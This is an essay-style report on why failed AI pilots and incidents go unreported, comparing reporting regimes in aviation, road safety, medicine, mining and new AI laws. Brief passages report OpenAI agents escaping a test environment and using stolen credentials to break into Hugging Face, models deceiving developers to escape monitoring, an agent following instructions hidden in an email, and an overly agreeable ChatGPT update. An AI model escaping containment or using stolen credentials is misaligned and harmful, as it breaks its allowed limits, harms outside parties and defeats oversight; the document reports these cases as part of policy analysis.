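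Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. In return, it could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

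Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given the reasons for such arrangements. The company wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious users. It would therefore show the information to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day, acknowledging the case for not publishing the material but seeing no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential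 (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason is the kind of cost that Verrecchia described. A confidential copy would reduce that cost but not remove it, since more people would have the information. White's letter didn't discuss that option. Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's books against known rules, but an evaluator of AI risk has to rely on judgement, which other researchers can't improve on without the evidence.

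METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, is valuable because readers then know that the evidence exists and won't mistake Anthropic for a company that never measured anything. They still can't assume the worst about the redacted evidence, because it isn't clear which result would be worst. Evidence that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, would be good news for its investors but would alarm people worried about losing control of the technology.

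The redaction rights didn't prevent criticism either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### When publishing could help attackers

Some failures are dangerous to describe in detail. If a bank published the exact prompt that got its AI agent to approve a false refund, fraudsters could try it on other banks. Security is therefore a good reason to remove details or delay publication until the flaw is fixed, but a weaker reason to hide that a pilot failed, because fraudsters learn very little from that fact alone.

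METR disclosed two of its own security incidents from 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR investigated both incidents with security consultants, concluded that the attackers had reached no sensitive information, and published an account on 31 August (METR, 2026). It called the incidents near misses and thought other organisations could learn from them. The disclosure was relatively easy because the damage was small. An organisation that had lost confidential data would have to worry about how its clients would react and possibly about legal consequences.

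### Careers and the dismissals at OpenAI

The person who knows most about a failed pilot is often the manager who proposed it. A bad report can end that manager's next project as well, which affects what senior managers hear before anyone considers publication. In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers and estimated that about 60% of status reports were biased, with optimistic bias about twice as common as pessimistic. The study covered ordinary software, but managers of AI pilots have similar reasons to make their projects look healthy. A company may publish nothing about a failed pilot because its executives believe it went fairly well.

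Employees can also worry about how their employer will react if they talk to outsiders. OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagree about whether that worry is justified at the company. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both accounts.

The dispute followed an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

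On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the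 researchers also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the rules it believes the researchers broke or described the information involved, and it may have legitimate reasons not to. The researchers haven't shown publicly that safety was the motive. Under either account, staff elsewhere in the company need to know what they may tell an outside evaluator. If they can't tell where the limit is, the safe choice is to share less. Written rules with examples would help even if all of OpenAI's claims are correct.

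METR's report came out more than a month before the dismissals, so they don't show that its investigation failed to get the facts. Any effect on openness would appear in later investigations, and would be hard to detect because outsiders don't know what an employee decided not to mention. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce the danger to employees, but evaluators would still need to work out which questions to ask.

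### What organisations gain by disclosing failures

An organisation that admits a weakness may find it easier to persuade people of its strengths. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, *Two-sided advertising*, found that advertisements which mentioned a drawback made the advertiser seem more credible. The drawbacks in advertisements are usually minor, though. A company that admits a serious failure, such as a translation tool that mistranslated medicine labels, may lose its customers.

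Openness can also help with recruitment, because many researchers want others to read their work. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by Scott Stern, compared job offers received by the same biologists and found that employers who let scientists publish and follow their own research interests tended to offer lower salaries. Apple, long known for secrecy, told AI researchers in December 2016 that it would start letting its staff publish. But recruitment is a reason to publish interesting research, which would seldom include an unsuccessful trial of scheduling software.

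Regulators can make silence about a failure much more damaging than the failure itself. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because officials believed Cruise had withheld safety information. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, later agreed to pay a federal safety regulator $1.5 million, and paid another $500,000 after admitting it had submitted a false report. The fines were small for General Motors, but losing the permits stopped the business in its most important market. But Cruise had to report the crash, and an organisation with no duty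 to report a failed pilot does not run the same risk.

American authorities have begun to punish companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, a practice lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI-driven investing. In January 2025 the commission found that Presto Automation, which sold voice systems for drive-through restaurants, had claimed that they removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders.

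Two other cases were about evidence from testing. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In Texas, the attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its system almost never made up anything serious. The attorney general thought the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertises such figures again, it will either explain how it calculates them or have an independent auditor check them.

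These cases support one assumption of the unravelling argument, since companies that risk a penalty for lying have more reason to be truthful in what they disclose. But the cases give companies much less reason to disclose in the first place. Pieces, for example, could comply either by publishing its error rate with a full explanation of the method or by no longer advertising one.

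## Voluntary and mandatory systems for reporting failures

Governments can change how much organisations gain or lose by disclosing a failure. A reporting regime is a set of rules or protections under which organisations or their staff report failures to a designated body. Some protect people who report voluntarily, and others require reporting. Transport and medicine have had both kinds for years, but the rules for AI are new and cover very little.

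### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the near miss but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

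The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised to waive some penalties for people who used it. Many in aviation were still wary of sending such reports to the agency that enforced the rules, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

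1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else describes an unsafe event or hazard on a paper or online form. A strip on the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
3. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
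4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add the studied reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

The analysts are mostly retired or active aviation workers, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the immunity that reporters receive. The FAA will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold: the violation was unintentional; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and the person sent the report within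 ten days, with the returned strip as proof of the date.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The scheme therefore protects people who report near misses but does not protect them from investigation when someone has been hurt.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Some reports come through airlines' own schemes, which can forward copies to NASA. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 company programmes of one type, run by 262 operators.

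NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or one for every 280. It can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some organisations have acted. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

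### Evidence that confidential reporting improves safety

NASA credits the system with helping to shape several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. But NASA accepts that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, navigation and training would explain much of that improvement even without the reports.

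American railways provide better evidence, because they introduced a similar system at a few sites and measured the results. In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a team of workers, managers and regulators reviews reports and recommends changes. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers four sites over 12 years. Derailments fell at three of them and injuries fell at one. At the first site, derailments caused by human factors fell by 41%. At the second, derailments fell by 30% and injuries by 18% during periods when staff used the system heavily.

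These results are encouraging, but they come from only four sites, and the system was not randomly assigned to them. Managers may also pay more attention to safety generally during periods of heavy reporting. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since published an evaluation of a newer trial at a major railroad, but it covers how to run the scheme rather than its effect on accidents.

Confidentiality also seems to improve the content of reports. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that confidential ones contained more information about latent failures (underlying weaknesses such as poor procedures). Pilots were more likely to report some kinds of mistakes than others, though, so even a good confidential system collects a selective sample.

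The FAA warns that ASRS reports generally shouldn't be used to measure trends. NASA doesn't verify them, and nobody knows what share of similar events people report. Intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded flights, so the drop isn't evidence that flying became safer. When reports rose again in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flights or more danger would also produce more reports.

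NASA once tried to fill this gap by surveying aircraft pilots about safety incidents. But a review concluded that the survey shouldn't be used to measure rates or trends either, as Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has instead ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order applies to crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. It includes prototypes on public roads, so it covers trials as well as finished products.

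NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current rules, which apply if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many of the less serious crashes monthly. They can leave out a crash with damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle hit theirs.

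The order counters a common excuse for silence by requiring a company to report as soon as it hears an allegation that meets the criteria, even if it hasn't checked the facts or disputes them. NHTSA also compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and publishes the data every month. Leaving out important facts can lead to a fine, as it did for Cruise.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a company with good sensors and data links learns about more crashes and so reports more. A maker of driver assistance systems that collects little data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. This is the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell organisations that measured their results and stayed silent from those that never measured them. The 2025 changes also made silence harder to interpret. Companies used to file a report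 every month even if they had no crashes, but now a company that files nothing may have had none or may have failed to report them.

Companies also don't have to give NHTSA their fleet size or mileage, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the reports. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses to the order, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects and more reporting would increase the burden. This leaves out failures with no collision, such as a self-driving car blocking a fire engine, which may delay a rescue. In July 2026 the head of the agency said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

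### California's reports on test vehicles

California's rules, which began in 2014, required some of the information that the federal order leaves out. Companies testing automated cars on public roads had ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death. Each year they also had to publish how many miles they had driven and how often a safety driver took over, or the system shut off, because of a failure or for safety. These "disengagements" include many near misses, and the mileage provides a denominator for calculating rates.

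The figures were still hard to compare. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019, an 88-fold improvement that is hard to explain by better software alone. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads or classifying fewer takeovers as necessary for safety. Publishing the figure also created a small danger, because test drivers who knew that each takeover would count against the company had a reason to delay taking over.

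The disengagement reports also stopped once a company moved from testing to full commercial use. In April 2025 the state proposed broader reporting that would include system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. A sensor can record hard braking automatically, which leaves the company less room for judgement. However, hard-braking records miss failures in which the car should have braked and didn't.

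### The duty to post clinical trial results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many medical trials to register them and post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Unlike an order to report crashes, this law covers trials that found no benefit.

Many sponsors miss the deadline. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and had posted them at all for 64%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not yet fined anyone. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in 2021. The researchers' group adds some pressure by running a public website that names sponsors with overdue results.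 It can do this only because the sponsors had to register their trials first.

The law also exempts small feasibility studies of medical devices, and many hospitals would first test an AI tool this way. The registry normally keeps a trial's registration private until regulators approve or clear the device. If the company abandons the device before then, the trial may never appear on the public list. Even so, 64% is far higher than the rate Maru and colleagues found for health AI studies, 20.6% of which had disclosed results within three years. The two groups differ in many ways, but the legal duty probably accounts for some of the gap.

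### Current AI reporting laws

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027.

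| Law | Who must report | What counts | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and organisations using them | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | National authorities | No duty to publish | EU whistleblower law, for reporting breaches of the Act |
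| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, and some deception of the developer by a model | The state Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yes, for staff responsible for the most serious risks |
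| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Similar to California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish individual reports | Only the state's general whistleblower law |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. Once it does, providers will usually have 15 days to report, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

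Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, and nobody is required to combine them. They found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

None of these duties covers a pilot that failed without serious harm. Nobody would normally have to report that a hospital dropped its letter-writing software because it saved no time, that a nurse caught a wrong dose suggested by an AI tool, or that a council's chatbot sent tenants to the wrong office. California's law comes closest to covering near misses, since a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in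 damage, from a single incident.

California also makes developers publish a report when they release a new frontier model. That duty doesn't apply to a model they test and then shelve, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Large developers must give California summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

Article 60 of the EU law applies to some failed pilots. A provider that tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market must register the test and tell a national authority its final outcome, or that it stopped early. This is a small trial registry, but only officials can see the entries unless the provider agrees to publish them. Article 60 also doesn't apply when a customer pilots a product already on sale, as the British departments did with Copilot.

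### How publishing safety records changed American mines

Most of these AI reports will reach regulators but not the public. Evidence from mining suggests that making information more visible matters even when it is not new. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Later that year Congress required mine operators that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial filings. The government already published the same records on a website.

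Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett studied the change in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). They compared mines whose owners had to include the records with mines whose owners didn't. Injuries fell by 13% more in the first group, and official citations for safety violations by 11% more, but output per hour of work also fell by about 0.9%.

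Mines might have reported fewer injuries to make their filings look better, but citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by almost as much. A more serious problem is that inspectors became stricter after the explosion. If they concentrated on large listed companies, some of the improvement may have come from inspections instead of disclosure. The study is still good evidence that showing executives and investors a safety record can change behaviour.

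AI companies couldn't copy the mining rule directly. Mines have counted injuries in a standard way for decades, but one AI company could call a mistake a serious failure while another called the same mistake a minor error. A similar rule for AI would probably work best with measures that are hard to reinterpret, such as whether a company completed a registered trial and published its result.

### Confidential reporting for AI near misses

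An AI version of the aviation system would let staff report near misses to a body that can't punish them. A nurse could report the wrong dose she caught, and the body could warn other hospitals that use the same software, without naming hers.

The aviation bargain only partly applies to AI deployments. The FAA can suspend aircraft pilots' licences, so its promise of leniency is valuable to them. A manager who ran a failed chatbot trial usually has no licence to lose and worries more about the employer. The railway scheme is a better model because participating railroads also agree not to discipline staff for the near misses they report. Ranney and colleagues found fewer disciplinary hearings at two of the four sites.

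Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies develop the most powerful AI models, and a report about an AI agent that almost bought illegal onion futures would identify Anthropic. Hospitals and local councils would be a better place to start, since many of them use similar products. The body receiving AI developers' reports might have to combine several before publishing anything.

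Over-reporting is manageable if analysts can sort reports quickly. In February 2026 NASA issued 36 alerts from almost 9,000 reports, so nearly all of them needed no urgent action. But a scheme open to every chatbot user could receive far more reports than analysts could read. Limiting it at first to workplace uses where a mistake could injure someone would reduce the number of reports.

Some reports would also contain trade secrets, private data or instructions that attackers could use. Ezell and colleagues propose separating the information that goes into an incident report from the information a company only has to keep and give to investigators on request. In its first report, a hospital could then say that an AI agent had followed malicious instructions hidden in an email, but keep the email and the agent's full activity log on its own computers.

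### A registry of AI pilots

A registry would reveal pilots that had no near misses and received no news coverage. Before starting a pilot, an organisation would enter the system's name and version, its purpose, the number of users, the outcomes it planned to measure and an end date. Afterwards, it would add the results or state that it never measured them.

The usual objection to mandatory registration is its cost. NHTSA allows two hours for each crash report, including time for an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. At that rate, registering all 3,611 uses in the 2025 US federal inventory would take about 7,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for four full-time staff. Analysing the results would take much longer, but an agency that plans to spend public money on a system ought to do that analysis anyway. A small company testing a writing assistant on five employees would gain little from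 registering, so a rule could begin with public bodies and with pilots that affect patients, benefit claimants or job applicants.

A more serious objection is that registration could become box-ticking. Clinical trial sponsors post many results late or not at all, and an organisation could register a vague aim such as "explore efficiency" that no result could contradict. Requiring one measurable outcome and automatically publishing a list of overdue results would help. Entries also need to stay on the registry permanently, unlike retired uses in the US federal inventory.

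A company may have good reason to hide a pilot from competitors while it is running. The registry could keep the pilot's entry private for a fixed period and then publish it automatically. The EU's rule for real-world tests is weaker because it sets no publication date, so a provider can keep the entry for a failed test private indefinitely.

### Publication clauses and reports from users

Governments could make more pilot results public by changing their contracts, without passing a new law. A clause could give the public body the right to publish its evaluation, overriding any licence term that forbids publication, and require the supplier to provide the usage data that the evaluators need. The body could also withhold the last payment until the evaluation is public. American law already lets federal funders withhold grants from researchers who fail to post required trial results.

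Suppliers might respond by raising prices or refusing to bid. A large government is well placed to insist, but a town council may not be, so councils would do better to adopt a standard clause together. The clause should also specify what the evaluation must contain. Otherwise, a two-page summary with one favourable percentage would satisfy it. It could require at least the number of users, how the evaluators measured the outcome, all the results they planned to collect, and why the pilot ended. Departments could remove security details and personal data without hiding whether the system worked.

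These measures rely on organisations to notice their own failures. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the people who use an AI system or are affected by it. Each scheme would cover one system, and whoever runs it would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. In April 2025, users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT far too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media work only for problems that many people notice and enjoy sharing. They know of no public scheme like the one they propose that is in mainstream use for AI.

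Pooling reports could be especially useful for small pilots. Suppose 20 hospitals each use the same software to draft 500 letters, and one letter in 500 leaves out a medicine. Each hospital should expect about one such mistake, which its staff could easily dismiss as bad luck. If staff notice and report half of the mistakes, a shared system will receive about ten similar reports about the same product.

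The same scheme could attract mistaken complaints or an organised campaign against a product, so a cluster of reports should prompt a check of the software, not be taken as proof of a fault. A supplier that collects the reports can leave the pattern unpublished, whereas a group of hospitals could share it with every member. To estimate how often the software makes the mistake, the hospitals would also need to record how many letters it had drafted and have someone check a random sample.

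## What unreported failures do to safety knowledge

When failed pilots go unreported, organisations miss useful warnings. They can also wrongly conclude from the reports they do have that a dangerous way of using AI is the best one.

### How missing failures make risky practices look good

In 2003 Jerker Denrell, a management researcher at Stanford, explained how missing failures can make risky practices look better than they are. Risky practices tend to produce either very good or very bad results, while cautious ones produce results in between. Companies with very bad results often close, and the business press seldom writes about them. Anyone who studies the remaining companies will find that many of the most successful took big risks, so risk-taking will seem to improve performance even if it made no difference on average among all the companies that tried it.

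Suppose 200 hospitals test software that drafts discharge letters. In 100 of them, a doctor checks every letter, and each hospital saves two hours a week. The other 100 skip the checks. Fifty of these have no trouble and save ten hours a week each. In the other 50, staff spend so long dealing with mistakes that each hospital loses six hours a week and drops the software. Skipping the checks saves an average of two hours, the same as keeping them, and it puts patients at risk. But someone who looks only at the hospitals still using the software will find 50 that save ten hours without checks and 100 that save two hours with them.

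The visitor would see the same figures even if skipping the checks were much worse. If each hospital in the unlucky half lost 20 hours a week instead of six, skipping the checks would lose hospitals an average of five hours a week.

Denrell's argument also applies to other gambles. Among surviving companies, acting on little information can look better than acting carefully, and putting all of a company's money into one project can look better than spreading it. A company that handed all its customer service to one AI agent and got lucky would seem better run than a company that tried five small pilots and dropped four. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes, they said they hadn't, "because we're interested in success" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

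A failed pilot can be easier to learn from than a failed company strategy. A hospital that drops an AI tool stays open, unlike a bankrupt company, so its staff can still explain what went wrong if someone asks.

### What sixty reports without harm can show

Missing failures can also distort a direct estimate of how often a system causes harm. Suppose hospitals publish 60 pilots of one kind of AI tool, and none of the reports mentions harm. The true harm rate could still be above zero, because 60 pilots might all go well by luck. If a share h of all pilots causes harm, and hospitals publish harmful and harmless pilots equally often, the chance of 60 harmless reports in a row is (1 − h)^60. The usual upper limit for h is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

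h = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.0487

A reader could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of pilots cause harm.

Now suppose hospitals publish 60% of the harmless pilots but only 10% of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the published pilots, q, is smaller than h:

q = 0.1h ÷ [0.1h + 0.6(1 − h)]

The 60 reports still put an upper limit of 0.0487 on q, but the reader wants to know h. Rearranging the formula gives:

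h ÷ (1 − h) = 6 × q ÷ (1 − q) = 6 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.9513 = 0.307

So h is 0.307 ÷ 1.307, or about 23%. The same 60 reports now allow a harm rate almost five times as high.

Suppose hospitals ran 124 pilots, of which 29 caused harm and 95 didn't. If each harmless pilot had a 60% chance of being published and each harmful one had a 10% chance, the hospitals would publish on average 57 harmless pilots and about three harmful ones. The chance that they would publish none of the harmful ones is 0.9^29, or about 5%.

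The table repeats the calculation for other publication rates. These rates are all invented, because nobody has measured how often organisations publish the results of pilots that caused harm.

| Harmless pilots published | Harmful pilots published | Highest harm rate that 60 harmless reports allow |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 9% |
| 60% | 10% | 23% |
| 60% | 1% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 2.5% |

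In the last row, harmful pilots are more likely to become public than harmless ones, as might happen when driverless cars crash on busy streets. Hearing no bad news is then stronger evidence of safety.

The 23% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. Readers who don't know the publication rates can't rule out a high rate of harm. More reports of the same kind would lower the limit only slowly. With publication rates of 60% and 10%, readers would need about 340 harmless reports to bring it back down to 5%. Researchers with a complete list of pilots would need only 60 harmless ones, provided they chose them at random and found out what happened in every one. They would still miss any harm that the hospitals hadn't noticed or hadn't connected with AI. Incident databases miss many mistakes for the same reasons.

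### Evidence that people learn from others' failures

Publishing a failure improves safety only if someone acts on the report. Researchers have studied learning from failure mostly in fields where failures are hard to miss, such as rocket launches and heart surgery.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit, including 426 failures, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterwards. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34% of what they had learned from successes. They calculated these percentages from how quickly the apparent benefit of past launches faded and didn't measure what engineers remembered.

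The organisations learned much less from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. In 2003 a similar loss of foam led to the destruction of Columbia and the deaths of seven astronauts. The inquiry that followed recommended 29 changes.

University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal", which is rarely true of failed AI pilots. Its main findings also concern what organisations learned from their own failures. Evidence about what people learn from others' failures would be more useful for judging the value of publishing.

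KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied both. They followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 operations between October 1999 and September 2009. The surgeons were learning a new form of bypass surgery, performed while the heart keeps beating. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital, as about 3% did. KC and colleagues estimated how a patient's risk of dying depended on the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon, and on those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals. The table converts their main estimates into changes in the odds of death.

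| Each additional earlier case | Change in the odds that a patient dies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | 2% to 38% higher |
| Surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | 0.02% to 1.4% lower |
| Colleague's failure | 3.5% lower | 7.1% lower to 0.3% higher |
| Colleague's success | 0.02% lower | 0.3% lower to 0.3% higher |

Surgeons seemed to learn from colleagues' failures but not from their own. KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on mistakes, so they look harder for lessons in other people's failures. The records can't confirm this explanation because they don't show what surgeons thought or how much they knew about one another's cases. The benefit from colleagues' failures is also uncertain because the interval for the estimate includes zero. Any benefit may have gone mainly to surgeons who had already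 lost patients themselves.

Failures at other hospitals had no significant effect. KC and colleagues made this comparison to rule out profession-wide changes as the explanation, but it also matters for AI pilots. A surgeon is much more likely to hear about a death in the next operating theatre than one in another city. If that explains the result, lessons don't spread between hospitals unless someone passes them on. But surgeons may instead have heard about deaths at other hospitals and learned nothing from them.

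In both studies failures could teach more than successes, but launch organisations improved after their own failures while surgeons got worse after theirs. KC and colleagues point out that an organisation can improve even if the person who failed does not, because co-workers learn from the failure or a new manager takes over. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that, in a later study of more than 300 heart surgeons at 133 Californian hospitals, surgeons improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse.

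### A flaw in the usual method

The launch study and the Massachusetts study may both have a statistical problem, because they predict each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on random data in which no learning was possible. They generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, and repeated this 1,000 times. A sound test would have found a significant effect about 5% of the time by chance, but this method found one closer to half the time.

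This is partly because the total of past failures changes only when a new failure happens. Every stretch of attempts with the same total, except perhaps the last, therefore ends in a failure after a run of successes. As a result, successes appear to lead to failure, and past failures appear to prevent it.

Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants. The usual method suggested that transplant centres learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produces in random data. In a simpler test on about 112,000 transplants, they checked whether a death within a day of one operation affected the centre's next patient. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die.

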